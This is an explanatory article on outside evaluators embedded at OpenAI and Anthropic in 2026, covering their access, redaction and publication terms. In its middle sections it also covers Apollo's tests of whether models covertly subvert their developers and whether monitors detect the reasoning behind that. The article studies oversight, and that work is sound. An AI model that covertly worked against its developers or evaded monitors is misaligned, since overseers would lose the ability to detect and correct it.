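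On 16 November, OpenAI signed separate agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research lab Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and will publish some findings.

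| Term | METR's pilot, early 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether in-house AI agents could run without human knowledge or permission | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | A separate question for each assessor, with an initial focus on alignment and safeguards in training and internal use |
| Access | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information | Close to an employee's for METR, less for others | Selected models, code, data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the question |
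| Control over publication | No company approval, but a company could leave silently | No veto over METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Any non-public information about the company | Narrow redactions of METR's reports | Confidential information |

The pilot had the advantage of covering four companies at once, while the later agreements give outsiders more access to one company at a time. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators. An evaluator confined to one training run can study it closely but can't follow a lead into another run without new permission. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.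 The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the best available test of what deep access can achieve. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing figures, staff surveys and records of the company's AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) quotes METR's list of the other data, which included measurements from several training stages, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results.

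Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied more on the company's measurements of those models than on its own tests.

METR relied partly on internal data to conclude that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz points out that the internal models refute an argument someone could make from public models alone, that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with the release of Claude Mythos. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration on the company's capability index from about 1.7 times to 1.9. METR used data on training to rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, which no outsider could have done from published scores.

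Other results are harder to interpret. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether METR overlooked one.

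METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for them. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious reason for caution, especially for anyone worried about AI research speeding up, and an investigation of that subject will produce an unusual amount of such information.

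METR handled the redactions well. It had the right to say that Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether important findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes withholding the evidence from readers more serious, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

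The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its October terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, whereas in October it promised to make only narrow redactions. METR's next reports should show whether the new terms lead to more disclosure. Another remedy is to let a second qualified reader, such as a government institute, see the unredacted version and report whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

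### Turning access into evidence

In September 2026, a week and a half after the first promises to embed evaluators, the think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which asks how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. An embedded evaluator can look at almost anything and still learn little, perhaps by asking a vague question or reading only the files that a colleague suggests. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

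Apollo's assessment of OpenAI shows one way to turn access into evidence. Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims for Apollo to examine in two stages:

- training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

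Each claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and one clear counterexample would refute any of the first three. Apollo should test the fourth claim before relying on the monitoring records for the third, because if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts is weak evidence that models haven't tried. Even with perfect detection, a sample of sessions with no attempts would only set an upper limit on how often models attempt subversion.

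Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say in conversation unless Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects the company from an employee's mistake or careless remark, but gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its staff know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

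In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that checking claims is the most urgent job. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

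A list of claims works well when both sides know what could go wrong, but open investigation is better at finding problems nobody thought to list, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. METR's November assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, shows how hard it is to meet Cotra's standard when most of the key evidence is a trade secret.

### Minimum conditions for embedded evaluators

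An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to an employee's. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on the terms such evaluators need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
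- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
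- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

By these conditions, Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks the strongest of the three on access. OpenAI's agreements offer more variety, with four organisations, but restrict what each can see. The pilot's silent exits fit poorly with the third condition. The conditions would not have prevented most of the redactions in METR's November assessment, because Anthropic could describe information that would help its rivals as critical intellectual property. Stronger conditions would require the company to justify each redaction to an outsider who can read the original.

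Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, work for organisations that would benefit if companies adopted the letter's proposals, although all signed in a personal capacity. Others are academics with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter warns that embedded evaluators can't replace greater public transparency or wider access for independent researchers.

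### Goodwill and a shared outlook

Critics object that evaluators can't hold a company to account if they need its permission and come from the same social world as its staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

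METR's account of the pilot supports part of this objection. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exits, and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the report's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

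METR's record is the best reply to the concern that evaluators will go easy on companies they work closely with. In May 2026, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and the company still gave it much deeper access a few months later. METR then questioned the August report as well. But both reviews accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a company must stop using a valuable model.

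The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose. Doing so would hurt the company's public reputation somewhat, especially if the agreement let METR explain why it had left, but a voluntary arrangement offers no stronger protection.

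Adding more evaluators would help with a shared outlook only if they differ in background as well as employer. People who know one another may be too trusting, and people who have spent years worrying about catastrophe may be too ready to see signs of it. A company could add a specialist in fraud or industrial accidents, who would know less about AI but more about how people in organisations avoid recognising their own problems. Very strict independence rules would exclude some of the few available specialists, because some have close ties to the companies' staff. For now, it is more practical to disclose those ties, keep people with the strongest conflicts of interest away from the final judgement, and publish enough evidence for a sceptic to check it.

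### A checklist for reading an outside evaluator's report

1. What question did the evaluators answer, and who chose it?
2. Which version of the model did they examine, and with which safeguards?
3. What did they ask to see that the company refused to show them?
4. How many people worked on it, for how long, and with how much computing power?
5. What did they receive from the company, including free use of its models, and what other ties do they have to it?
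6. Could the company veto, delay or redact the report, or leave without anyone knowing?
7. Which conclusions can a reader check, and which depend on redacted evidence or the company's word?
8. What result would have led the evaluators to the opposite conclusion?
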